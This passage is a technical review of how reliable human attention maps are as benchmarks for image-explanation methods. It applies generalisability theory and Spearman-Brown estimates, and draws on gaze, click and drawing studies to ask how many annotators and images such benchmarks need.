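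*Generalizability Theory*, a set of course notes, gives two options for a fixed facet. Researchers can average over its conditions if that average makes sense, in which case the interaction with the facet becomes part of the universe score. Otherwise they should run a separate G study for each condition. For maps, averaging over two fixed tasks would give a universe score variance of $0.30 + 0.10/2 = 0.35$ and, with ten annotators, an error variance of 0.035. The coefficient for the same twenty maps would then be 0.91, compared with 0.78 when the tasks were random.

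It is hard to say whether elicitation tasks should be treated as fixed or random. One reason to treat them as fixed is that only a few are in common use, and researchers invented them for different purposes, so they are not a random sample. But a paper that fixes the task should limit its claims to that task. If it has maps from free viewing and reports a reliability of 0.87, it can say that an explanation map resembles where people look when viewing freely. If it says that the explanation resembles "human attention" or "what humans find important", readers will assume that the task doesn't matter, and the coefficient that supports this broader claim is the one that treats tasks as random.

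Averaging over tasks isn't always desirable either. If gaze and drawn regions measure different things, their average may be highly reproducible but represent neither.

### Relative and absolute error

The generalisability coefficient includes only **relative error**, which changes how locations compare with each other. An annotator who adds the same amount to every location leaves that comparison unchanged, but **absolute error** includes such overall shifts. Replacing relative error with absolute error in the denominator gives the **index of dependability**, $\Phi$, which is never higher than the generalisability coefficient.

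*Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example with a universe score variance of 0.25, a relative error of 0.09 and an absolute error of 0.12. The generalisability coefficient is $0.25/0.34 = 0.74$, and the index of dependability is $0.25/0.37 = 0.68$.

The gap can be wider for maps, because some people mark much more than others. If the variance components for overall shifts are 0.15 for annotators, 0.05 for tasks and 0.05 for their combination, ten annotators on one task have an index of dependability of 0.57 across tasks, compared with a generalisability coefficient of 0.65.

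As with the intraclass correlation, the right choice depends on the score. The generalisability coefficient suits Pearson correlation, and the index of dependability suits mean absolute difference. The index also suits IoU better, at least when the researcher applies a fixed threshold to the consensus map, because a panel that marks generously will push more locations over the threshold than one that marks sparingly.

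### From locations to explanation methods

Most people use a benchmark to find out which explanation method is best. The methods are then the things being measured, and images become a facet. Generalisability theory allows this switch because any source of variation can be the thing measured. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* calls whatever the researcher wants to tell apart the "facet of differentiation" and everything else "facets of instrumentation".

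Suppose that the researcher scores every method on every image against every annotator's map. Some images may be hard for all the methods, and some annotators may draw maps that are hard to match, but neither affects the ranking. The ranking depends on four components, again with invented values:

| Component | What it represents | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Some methods score higher than others overall | 0.05 |
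| Method × image | A method does unusually well or badly on one image | 0.40 |
| Method × annotator | A method suits one annotator's habits | 0.01 |
| Residual | Everything else | 0.54 |

The coefficient for the ranking has the same form as before, with $n_i$ images and $n_a$ annotators:

$$E\rho^2_{\text{methods}} = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ma}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mia}}{n_i n_a}}$$

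| Images | Annotators, each marking every image | Human maps | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.89 |

Going from 10 to 50 annotators on 20 images requires 800 extra maps and barely improves the ranking. Even with unlimited annotators, the coefficient would reach only 0.71, because the 20 images might favour one method, and having more people mark the same images can't correct for that. Collecting the 800 maps on new images instead raises the coefficient to 0.90.

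There is a limit to this, as the last row shows. With a fixed budget of maps, the residual term is the same for every design, so the researcher only has to balance the other two. Minimising $\sigma^2_{mi}/n_i + \sigma^2_{ma}/n_a$ while keeping $n_i n_a$ constant gives

$$\frac{n_i}{n_a} = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{\sigma^2_{ma}}$$

which is 40 here, or 200 images and 5 annotators. With only two annotators marking everything, their personal habits start to affect the result. Crowdsourcing can avoid this by giving each image to different people. If 500 images each had two annotators who marked nothing else, the method × annotator component would be averaged over 1,000 people, and the coefficient would be 0.97.

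These figures depend on the method × image component being the largest. That seems plausible for varied photographs, because an explanation method that draws coarse blobs will do well on a large dog and badly on a distant bird. The relative sizes of the components could differ in a benchmark of near-identical chest scans marked by doctors from different specialties, and a pilot study would have to measure them.

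A benchmark with twenty nearly perfect consensus maps could still rank the methods badly, so reporting only the reliability of the maps does not show that the ranking would hold for new images.

### A score against the average map is not the average score

The calculation for methods scored each explanation map against one annotator at a time and averaged the scores. Most benchmarks instead average the human maps first and then compute one score. The results can differ a lot. In the example of the dog on grass, the explanation map's correlations with the three annotators were 0.76, 0.67 and 0, which average 0.48, but its correlation with their consensus map was 0.61.

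For Pearson correlation, the relationship is easy to derive if we first rescale each annotator's map to have a variance of 1. The covariance between the explanation map and the consensus map is then proportional to $\bar r_E$, the average of the explanation's correlations with the $k$ annotators. But averaging maps that disagree flattens them, so the consensus map has a variance of less than 1. If $\bar r_H$ is the average correlation between pairs of annotators, then

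$$r(E,\bar H) = \frac{\bar r_E}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(k-1)\,\bar r_H}{k}}}$$

The denominator is at most 1, so when $\bar r_E$ is positive, the score against the consensus map is at least as high as the average score.

On a single image, the denominator is the same for every explanation method, so it can't change their ranking. It can change the ranking across images because it is smaller where annotators disagree more. If ten annotators agree completely about one image and correlate at only 0.1 about another, the denominators are 1 and 0.44, respectively.

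| | Image with full agreement | Image with little agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P, average of ten scores | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Method Q, average of ten scores | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Method P, score against consensus map | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Method Q, score against consensus map | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Method P is slightly ahead on the average of the scores, but method Q is clearly ahead against the consensus maps. Scoring against consensus maps gives extra weight to the image that people disagreed about, which is probably not what most researchers intend.

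With IoU, the ranking of two explanation maps on a single image can reverse depending on whether they are scored against the majority region or against each annotator separately. If three annotators each mark an animal's face and two other patches of the same size that nobody else marks, the majority region is the face alone. A map that highlights only the face has an IoU of 1 with the majority region but only 0.33 with each annotator. A map that copies one annotator exactly has an IoU of 0.33 with the majority region but averages 0.47 across the annotators.

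The better score depends on whether the researcher wants to know how close an explanation is to the population average or to a typical person. Either way, the variance components must come from the score the benchmark reports. For consensus scores, a researcher can divide the annotators into separate panels, build a consensus map from each panel for every image, and treat panels instead of individual annotators as the facet.

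### Testing rankings by treating images as raters

Studies of other metrics provide some evidence that the method × image component is important. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used agreement between raters to test faithfulness metrics. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods by their scores on the metric, and measured agreement between the images with Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than expected by chance.

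The study used a small convolutional network, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes), four explanation methods and an edge detector. The edge detector served as a baseline because it outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. None of the three metrics used human maps. The first deletes pixels one at a time, starting with those that the explanation rates most important, and records how far the network's confidence falls. The second starts with the least important pixels, whose deletion should have little effect if the explanation is good. The third changes single pixels and correlates the effect of each change with the pixel's rated importance.

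The table shows alpha for the four explanation methods without the edge detector. The two deletion metrics removed 100 pixels.

| Metric | Deleted pixels set to the average colour | Deleted pixels set to random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, still well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that a metric's average score does not reliably predict how well a method will explain a future image.

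That seems right for a single future image, but the average ranking could still be stable. If alpha behaves roughly like the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula suggests that averaging over 16 images would raise an alpha of 0.37 to 0.9, and that averaging over 216 would do the same for an alpha of 0.04. The test set had 10,000 images, and the 95% confidence intervals around the average deletion scores were very narrow.

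In tests by Tomsett and colleagues, deleting the most important pixels first ranked the methods in the opposite order from deleting the least important first. The edge detector was among the best on the second metric, even though it ignores the network. The colour used to fill the deleted pixels also changed the ranking in some cases. In generalisability theory, the metric and the fill colour are two more facets, and averaging over more images doesn't reduce the error they contribute. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset and describe their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general finding about these metrics.

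Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same test to a different kind of metric and got more encouraging results. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of the target class and two of other classes, and measured precision, the share of an explanation's positive importance for the target class that fell on the two target-class photographs. They compared eight explanation methods on two convolutional networks.

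| Mosaics | Alpha for precision, ResNet50 | Alpha for precision, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The ranking was fairly consistent when the classes were easy to tell apart and the network was ResNet50. It was much less consistent for the mountain dogs, where a network might reasonably find evidence for one breed in a photograph of the other. LIME had the best average precision on ResNet50 but came fifth on VGG11, so a ranking that is consistent across images may not carry over to another network.

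High consistency does not guarantee quality, as one result in the study suggests. For four methods that can also assign negative importance, the researchers calculated sensitivity, the positive share of the importance on the target photographs. On the mountain dogs with ResNet50, the ranking by sensitivity had an alpha of 0.98, the highest in the study. But one of the four methods, B-cos, assigns hardly any negative importance, so its sensitivity will be close to 1 whatever the picture contains. The near-perfect agreement probably reflects stable differences in how much negative importance the methods assign, and is a poor measure of whether they find the evidence for a breed.

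The same test would work on a benchmark of human maps. For each image, researchers could rank the explanation methods by their scores against that image's consensus map, then calculate alpha across the images. They would not need to collect any new annotations.

### Dividing a budget between items and raters

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off between breadth and depth for categorical ratings, such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is unsafe, rather than for saliency maps. They examined how to divide a fixed budget between $N$ items and $K$ ratings per item when comparing two AI models with human judgements. They fitted a simulator to several datasets, generated ratings for two models of which one was truly better, and looked for the smallest budget that would detect the difference at the 5% significance level.

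The best division depended mostly on the metric used to score the models. One metric was accuracy, which compares a model's answer with the most common human answer. Another was total variation, which compares the whole distribution of answers and so distinguishes a comment that 60% of people find toxic from one that 90% do.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings, and ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings, and ratings per item |
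|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500, with 1 per item | 1,000, with 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000, with 1 per item | 500, with 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500, with 2 per item | 1,000, with 140 per item |

When the metric was accuracy, it was generally best to collect one or two ratings for as many items as possible. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model came out ahead in 86% of runs with 2,500 items rated once each, but in only 41% with 25 items rated 100 times each. Concentrating the ratings on a few items lowered this rate much less when the metric was total variation, from 86% to 82%.

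Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise practitioners that the usual one to five ratings per item are often too few, and that more than ten are often needed to capture the range of opinion. They add that a budget of around 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide it to suit the metric. An earlier simulation study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), similarly found that collecting up to 100 ratings per item can be the better use of a fixed budget.

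The small budgets for total variation deserve some caution, because a thousand ratings at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments, too few to represent everything people write online. Pandita and colleagues also say they could not afford to check the simulations against newly collected data.

Unlike the simulations, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) used real ratings and found that collecting one rating for each of $n$ documents produced consistently more stable rankings than collecting two ratings for each of $n/2$. The paper therefore recommends spending the budget on more items. It had only three ratings per item, so it could not test the designs with very many ratings per item that did well in the simulations.

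The results may conflict less than they seem to. When a score is a simple average of ratings, noise in each rating largely cancels out over many items. When a score compares distributions, one or two ratings estimate each item's distribution very poorly, and the error doesn't cancel, because noise usually makes two distributions look further apart. Benchmarks based on human maps include both kinds of score. Like accuracy, IoU with a majority region discards minority opinions, while correlation with a consensus map uses the share of people who marked each location. But a human map contains a value for every location, so it holds much more information than one toxicity rating. None of these studies shows how many maps to collect per image.

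*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) extended the analysis to account for the behaviour of individual raters. This made differences between models less statistically significant, and detecting them required larger budgets. The method requires a record of which ratings came from the same person, which public benchmarks often leave out. A G study of human maps requires the same information. If a benchmark releases only its consensus maps, nobody else can estimate the variance components or work out whether more annotators, more images or another task would improve it most.

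## What measurements show about the number of observers

A brief search found no study that applies classical test theory or generalisability theory to human maps collected for scoring explanations. The closest work, by Fresz and colleagues, used psychometric methods to test metrics and collected no human maps. The figures below therefore come from related data, mostly from research on where people look. They show roughly how noisy one person's map is, which is the main thing a benchmark designer needs to know before deciding how many people to recruit.

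### Gaze maps from up to 1,248 viewers

The largest measurement comes from a science museum in Amsterdam, where 1,248 visitors looked at a single busy picture. *When is enough enough?* (Hoogerbrugge, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first five seconds of each visitor's gaze and reanalysed laboratory gaze recordings for 249 images, each viewed by at least 84 people.

For each group size $n$, they repeatedly drew $n$ people at random, made a blurred map of the group's gaze and compared it with the gaze of a separate half of the participants (624 people in the museum, 42 in the laboratory). Their version of NSS standardises the group's map, then averages its values over the places where the separate half looked more than average.

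In the museum data, the score rose from 0.48 with one viewer to 0.97 with 13. Further increases of about 5% each required raising the number of viewers to 20, 34, about 100 and then about 300. In the laboratory data, the corresponding steps went from 10 viewers to 16 and then 32, and the next required more than the 42 available. The kind of image made little difference. Going from 15 to 20 viewers raised the score by 2.1% for urban scenes and by 3.4% for images of random noise, with natural scenes in between.

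Hoogerbrugge and colleagues conclude that each extra person adds very little after about 40. These small gains still add up, and the museum NSS score rose by another 16% between 40 viewers and 624. Some of this rise probably comes from the metric, because NSS has no upper limit. The researchers also computed the AUC, which is the chance that a map gives a higher value to a place where people looked than to one where they didn't. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, and it rose by only 1.3% over the same range. They recommend AUC over NSS, especially for groups smaller than 30.

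The study doesn't report reliability, but we can estimate it from the curves. Adding viewers leaves the expected overlap between the small group's map and the other half's region unchanged. It does reduce the noise in the map, and hence the standard deviation that NSS divides by. If viewers' errors are independent, NSS should therefore grow with the square root of reliability:

$$\frac{\mathrm{NSS}_n}{\mathrm{NSS}_1} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho_n}{\rho_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho_1}}$$

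In the laboratory data, the score was 0.68 with one viewer and 1.25 with ten, which gives a single-viewer reliability $\rho_1$ of about 0.22. The equation then predicts 1.32 for 16 viewers and 1.38 for 32, and the measured scores were 1.32 and 1.39. The museum scores for one and 13 viewers give a reliability of 0.18 and predict 1.06 for 34 viewers, where the measured score was 1.07. These predictions are surprisingly accurate, given that Spearman and Brown devised the formula for tests. However, it underestimates the score for a much larger group of 600 museum visitors, predicting 1.12 when the measured score was 1.25.

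A single viewer's map is therefore very noisy, and even the figure of about 0.2 partly reflects viewing habits unrelated to the picture. Museum visitors, for example, mostly started by looking at the centre of the screen, because text had just appeared there.

Some researchers count how often people look at a marked region instead of comparing whole maps. Visitors to the museum looked at one figure in the picture, a paddler, about 1.2 times each. The average usually fell between 0.7 and 1.8 for random groups of ten, and between 1.07 and 1.42 for groups of 100. Ten times as many people made the range about a third as wide, as the square-root rule predicts. The range for groups of 1,000, from 1.21 to 1.26, was even narrower than the rule predicts, but this is misleading because the groups were drawn from the same 1,248 people, so any two had at least 752 members in common.

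### Consistency curves and the infinite observer

Saliency researchers more often measure inter-observer consistency, which is how well a map of some people's fixations predicts where another person looks. In *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection*, Wilming, Betz and colleagues (2011) plotted this consistency against the number of people used to make the map, with data from 48 viewers of natural and urban scenes. They left out one viewer, made a map from $n$ of the others, and computed the AUC for predicting the left-out viewer's fixations. With all 47 others, the average AUC was 0.802 for natural scenes and 0.846 for urban ones.

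Adding a twenty-first viewer raised the AUC by 0.001, and adding a forty-first raised it by 0.0002. Wilming and colleagues therefore treat the consistency of about 20 people as a practical upper limit for models that predict gaze. The gain from each added viewer falls roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the number of viewers. If that pattern continued, all the viewers after the twentieth would together add about 0.02 to the AUC.

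Much of the AUC has nothing to do with the image. A map of where people looked in *other* natural scenes scored 0.729, only 0.073 below the score from 47 people who had viewed the scene itself. A difference of 0.02 is substantial compared with that gap. The image-independent map scored only 0.673 on urban scenes, which leaves more room for improvement.

To estimate what an unlimited number of people would achieve, researchers fit a curve to the scores of small groups and extend it. Banitalebi-Dehkordi, Nasiopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmark 3D eye-tracking dataset for visual saliency prediction on stereoscopic 3D video*, did this with 24 viewers. They took every possible group of one to 12 people, used its map to predict the fixations of everyone else, and fitted

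$$\mathrm{AUC}(x) = a x^b + c$$

where $x$ is the size of the group. When $b$ is negative, the first term shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so $c$ is the score of the "infinite human observer".

The limit $c$ is hard to estimate because it depends on the shape of the curve beyond the largest group. For example, the hypothetical curves $0.80 - 0.15/x$ and $0.822 - 0.118/\sqrt{x}$ differ by less than 0.002 for every group of four to 12 people, but the first levels off at 0.80 and the second at 0.82. For a single viewer, the curves give clearly different scores of 0.65 and 0.70, so it helps to keep the smallest groups in the fit. Classical test theory provides another check for correlation and NSS. It predicts that the gap below the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/x$ for large groups, so a fitted $b$ far from −1 is a reason to doubt the extrapolation.

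### Clicks on a blurred image

Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues (2017), in *BubbleView*, measured how well click maps predict eye fixations as clicks accumulate. They asked about 40 online participants per image to describe each of 51 charts and infographics, clicking to sharpen parts of it as they wrote. They then tested how well the click maps predicted the fixations of 33 people in a separate eye-tracking study, and fitted a power curve of the same form to estimate the score with an unlimited number of participants.

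With 10 to 15 people, the click maps reached 97–98% of the fitted limit. For photographs, Kim and colleagues gave participants ten seconds to click wherever they wanted to look, then scored the click maps as a percentage of how well eye-tracked viewers predicted each other. Maps from ten participants scored 78% and maps from 54 scored 80%, while the fitted limit was 82%.

More clickers wouldn't close the remaining gap of 18 percentage points, because clicking and looking are different tasks. For example, people tend to look near the centre of a picture, but the clicks didn't cluster there. In generalisability theory, this error would come from the elicitation task.

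These percentages measure how well clicks predict gaze, but the relationship between NSS and reliability also gives a rough estimate of how repeatable the click maps are. On charts, ten people's clicks reach 97% of the limit, so their map has a reliability of about $0.97^2$, or 0.94. For photographs, the figure is $(78/82)^2$, or 0.90. A single clicker would then have a reliability of about 0.6 on charts and 0.5 on photographs, more than twice the figure for a free viewer's gaze. These estimates rely on the extrapolated limits and assume that the clickers' errors are unrelated to the eye-tracked viewers' gaze. Comparing maps from two separate groups of clickers would be a better test.

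Reliability may have been higher partly because each person supplied more data. Participants spent about three minutes on each chart and made 55 to 103 clicks, depending on how large an area each click revealed. Instructions also affected the results. When Kim and colleagues used fewer than 12 people on web pages, click maps were closer to gaze if participants described the page than if they explored it freely. This advantage disappeared with more people and a longer viewing time.

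Continuous mouse movements were noisier than clicks because they also record the path between points of interest. On the photographs, it took more than 30 people using SALICON's mouse-movement method to match 12 people who clicked.

### Repeated sessions are not extra people

Yang, Ameloot and colleagues (2026), in *Digit-tracking reveals curiosity-driven visual attention in macaque monkeys*, used a touchscreen version of the same idea. Five macaques explored 59 blurred pictures by sliding a finger over them, which sharpened the area near the fingertip. The researchers excluded two animals that spent too much time touching the screen outside the pictures. For each picture, they averaged the maps from increasing numbers of sessions and correlated each result with the average of all the sessions. It took an average of 17.69 sessions (standard deviation 4.09) to account for 90% of the explainable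 variance.

The sessions came from three animals that saw the same pictures repeatedly. More sessions would therefore give a better estimate of what those three look at, but wouldn't show how a fourth animal differs. So the result doesn't mean that a benchmark needs 18 people.

As in MultiEmo-Bench, the full average included the sessions being compared with it, which inflates the agreement. The three animals supplied about 28 usable sessions per picture, so an 18-session average would have shared 64% of its variance with the full average even if every map had been pure noise. If errors are independent, the squared correlation between an $n$-session average and the average of all $N$ sessions that include it is $\rho_n/\rho_N$, where $\rho_n$ is the reliability of an $n$-session average. The 90% therefore corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.73 for the 18-session average.

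The study is more useful for showing how much one individual varies. When two of the macaques viewed the same picture in different eye-tracking sessions, each animal's maps correlated with one another at only 0.20 to 0.40 on average, depending on the animal and the kind of picture. If people vary similarly, some of the noise in a human gaze map comes from when someone looked rather than from differences between viewers. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier digit-tracking study in which about seven human participants accounted for 95% of the variance, but they caution that the human and monkey figures aren't directly comparable.

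### The same fixations can give a higher ceiling

Measured consistency depends on how researchers turn the fixations into a map, as well as on the number of viewers. Most researchers apply the same one-degree blur everywhere. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, kept the existing fixations and changed only how they were turned into a map.

A single width is a poor compromise when an image contains both a small face that everyone looks at and a large background that people look at here and there. The blur smears the cluster on the face, but leaves isolated bumps in the background. Agrawal and colleagues therefore gave each fixation $x_j$ its own width,

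$$h_j = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\tilde p(x_j)}}$$

where $\tilde p$ is a first, rough estimate of how densely fixations fall at that point. The blur is narrow where fixations crowd together and wide where they are sparse. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall scale.

They then mixed this map with three others: a map of the general tendency to look at the centre, a uniform map, and the prediction of DeepGaze MSDB, a neural network trained to predict gaze. For each image, they chose the widths and mixing weights that best predicted each viewer from all the others. They measured prediction quality in bits per fixation. Each extra bit means the map gives twice as much probability, on average, to the places where the left-out viewer looked.

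| Dataset | Viewers per image | Median gain in consistency, bits per fixation | Median relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Freeview | 10 | 0.26 | 15% |
| MIT1003 | 15 | 0.21 | 10% |
| CAT2000 | 18 | 0.11 | 6% |
| DAEMONS | 200 | 0.08 | 5% |

The gains are relative to a method that already tuned its blur to each dataset. The usual one-degree blur did so much worse that most of the paper's charts cut it off. The gain was largest in the dataset with ten viewers, where each fixation matters most, but some gain remained with 200. On a set of videos with 32 viewers, measured consistency rose from 2.00 to 3.05 bits. Under the old method, a leading gaze-prediction model had seemed almost as good as people, at 1.91 bits.

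An estimate of the ceiling can also be too high. Some benchmarks pool all the fixations into one map and test the map on those same fixations, so each fixation helps predict itself. In a test on 75 images, Agrawal and colleagues found that this inflated consistency by 0.30 to 0.35 bits, more than the median gain from their better method on any of the four image datasets. For the main estimate of a benchmark's ceiling, they recommend predicting each fixation from a map built without it. A second estimate, from a map built without any of that viewer's fixations, would measure how well the map predicts where a new person looks.

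Part of the new ceiling should be treated with some caution. On two of three held-out test sets, DeepGaze MSDB had a higher AUC than the old estimate of human consistency, but not than the new one. The new estimate, however, includes DeepGaze MSDB and can give it all the weight. A properly tuned mixture can therefore hardly predict people worse than the network does alone, at least when the score is bits per fixation. The researchers reply that this is not circular, because the network contributes what it learned from other images and never saw the one under test. That is a fair defence if the aim is to predict people, but a map used as a standard for explanations would be partly produced by a neural network, with the same risk of bias as HSI's maps. The variable blur avoids this problem and brought substantial gains without the network.

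The effect of the choice of method on a benchmark depends on the score used. NSS uses the raw fixations, so a better map changes the ceiling but not the score of any explanation. Pearson correlation uses the blurred map as its target, so changing the blur changes every score and possibly the ranking. Changing the blur would also change the estimate of about 0.2 for a single viewer's reliability, which applies only to maps with a one-degree blur.

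### How current benchmarks compare

Most explanation benchmarks use far fewer people per item than the gaze studies. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for explaining vision-language models, uses human maps from at least three people. The table compares it with datasets from earlier sections. The last column gives the reliability that one person's map would need for the consensus map to reach 0.8, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

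| Dataset or study | What people did | People per item | Single-person reliability needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSB | Looked at a photograph while explaining its label | Up to 47 | 0.08 |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Lassoed regions or selected words | 10 | 0.29 |
| Saliency-Bench, gender and environment | Marked relevant regions | 5 | 0.44 |
| Saliency-Bench, lung nodules | Outlined nodules | Up to 4 | 0.50 |
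| *GLIMPSE* | Made human attention maps | At least 3 | 0.57 |
| ClickMe | Painted regions in a game | 2.4 on average | 0.63 |
| CheXlocalize | Outlined findings on X-rays | Up to 2 | 0.67 |
| *Bridging Human and Model Attention* | Looked at X-rays | 1 | 0.80 |

The table leaves out PASTA because Kazmierczak and colleagues mainly collected ratings, whose reliability says nothing about that of a map.

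Single-viewer reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.22 for gaze mean that a benchmark would need about 15 to 18 viewers to reach a reliability of 0.8, and about 33 to 41 to reach 0.9. With three viewers, a free-viewing benchmark would reach only 0.40 to 0.46. These numbers are based on five seconds of free viewing. People who look at an image in order to explain its label have more focused gaze, so fewer of them might be enough, but nobody seems to have measured how reliability changes with the number of viewers for that task. The reliability of the single radiologist in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* is harder to judge, because experts reading X-rays may agree more than museum visitors do, or may each search in their own way.

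Clicks seem to require fewer people. If BubbleView's rough estimates are right, three to five people would reach 0.8 and six to ten would reach 0.9. A benchmark designer could reasonably start with ten people and check the result by comparing two groups of five.

There is much less evidence for drawn regions. Agreement between ClickMe's players suggests that it would take three to five people to reach 0.8 and seven to ten to reach 0.9, with the higher numbers applying once the pattern common to all images is removed. But ClickMe's players paint in a game that rewards quick recognition, so these estimates may not apply to people drawing a lasso at leisure. ClickMe also has too few maps per photograph to test the prediction with larger groups.

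There is no measured curve of reliability against the number of observers for lassoed regions, expert outlines or marked words. Kim and colleagues describe a collection of posters and advertisements in which 35 people marked the important regions of each design. Its creators found the individual maps noisy and the average plausible, but this doesn't show whether 35 people were too many or too few. Outlines of a tumour and lassos around "whatever explains the label" could also differ greatly in reliability, so it wouldn't be safe to apply the number of observers needed for one to the other.

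Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark, which has ten annotators per photograph, could fill part of this gap. If the individual masks still exist, researchers could randomly split the annotators into two groups of up to five and compare the groups' maps over many photographs. This would directly measure how agreement changes with group size for lassoed regions, without new annotation.

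## Whether there is one human map to agree on

People may have different and equally sensible ideas about what matters in a picture. Every calculation of how many annotators a benchmark needs treats differences between them as error, which averaging removes. When annotators sensibly disagree, averaging their maps can produce a stable consensus map that doesn't match any individual annotator's view.

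Suppose people mark the parts of a photograph, divided into 100 patches, that show it is an office. Half the population marks the ten patches with a computer, and the other half marks the ten with a bookshelf. A large panel's consensus map has a value of about 0.5 on all twenty patches and 0 elsewhere. Maps from two people in the same group correlate at 1, and maps from two people in different groups correlate at −0.11. The average correlation over random pairs is 0.44, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average map of 20 annotators a reliability of 0.94. Yet even a perfectly stable consensus map correlates at only 0.67 with any individual's map, because it combines two regions that nobody marked together.

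You can't detect the split between the two groups from the reliability. If each person instead marked ten of the same twenty patches at random, the consensus map, the average correlation and the reliability would all be the same. Only the correlations between individual pairs of people would differ. With two groups, every pair correlates at either 1 or −0.11, whereas with random marking nearly all pairs fall between 0.2 and 0.7.

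A majority vote makes things worse. In a panel with an odd number of people, the majority region is either the computer or the bookshelf, depending on which group happens to be larger. Two such panels agree completely or not at all, so their expected IoU is 0.5 regardless of panel size.

### How the elicitation task changes the map

The same people can also produce different maps depending on how researchers collect them. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) had 25 people categorise 60 photographs three times. The first time, an eye tracker recorded where they looked while they chose a category (spontaneous gaze). The second time, they deliberately looked at the areas most relevant to their choice (gaze-pointing). The third time, they outlined the relevant area.

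A third of the photographs showed a single object (a lighthouse or a windmill), a third showed indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms), and a third showed landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). The researchers compared each consensus map with a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-152, a convolutional network, using Pearson correlation and the Dice score. For the Dice score, they kept only the 5% of the image where each map was strongest. Both regions are then the same size, so the score is the share of one that lies inside the other. Two regions placed at random would score 0.05 on average.

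The table shows the Dice score followed by the correlation.

| Elicitation task | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.30 |
| Gaze-pointing | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.28 |
| Drawing | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.52 | 0.06 / 0.55 |

Measured by Dice score, the effect of the task depended on the kind of picture. For objects, drawings matched Grad-CAM better than either kind of gaze did. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze matched it least. For landscapes, the differences between tasks were not statistically significant, and the drawings overlapped with Grad-CAM about as much as random regions would.

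The correlations differ, with drawing scoring much higher for all three kinds of image. Both results are plausible. When several people outline a whole desert, their consensus map is broad and flat, like many Grad-CAM maps, which probably raises the correlation. But a few votes then determine which 5% of the desert is strongest, and the Dice score uses only that part.

Switching the human task from spontaneous gaze to drawing would raise Grad-CAM's average correlation from 0.28 to 0.54 without changing the network or the explanation method. Müller and colleagues warn against concluding that drawing is the better task, because that would assume the similarity they set out to test.

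The human maps also differed from each other. The two gaze maps correlated at 0.64 to 0.80, depending on the kind of picture, but the drawn maps and the spontaneous gaze maps correlated at only 0.28 to 0.50. The same 25 people made all the maps, so the gap can't come from recruiting different annotators. Some of it could come from practice, because everyone did the tasks in the same order and had seen each picture twice before drawing.

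Drawing also left more room for personal strategies. In the indoor scenes, some people outlined one object, such as a computer screen, while others outlined the desk area or almost the whole room. On average, 74% of an indoor scene fell inside at least one person's outline, compared with 14% of an object photograph. Spontaneous gaze covered only 19% of the indoor scenes. Müller and colleagues suggest that eye tracking may be better when an image has no clearly relevant area, because it gives more consistent maps. But some of that consistency comes from habits such as looking at the centre, which they observed even when the centre contained nothing informative.

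### Differences between people that persist

People differ consistently in how much they look at faces and text, so their disagreement over gaze is not pure noise. *OSIEshort* (Linka and de Haas, 2020) measured this in 103 people who looked freely at 700 everyday scenes. The time they spent on faces ranged from 28% to 53% of their total viewing time on labelled objects, and people's shares in one random half of the images correlated at 0.96 with their shares in the other half. For text, the shares ranged from 8% to 21% and correlated at 0.90.

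The differences also lasted. In a second session about 16 days later, 40 photographs were enough for the shares for faces and text to correlate above 0.7 with those from the first session. A benchmark that uses the same three annotators for every image will therefore reflect their preferences throughout.

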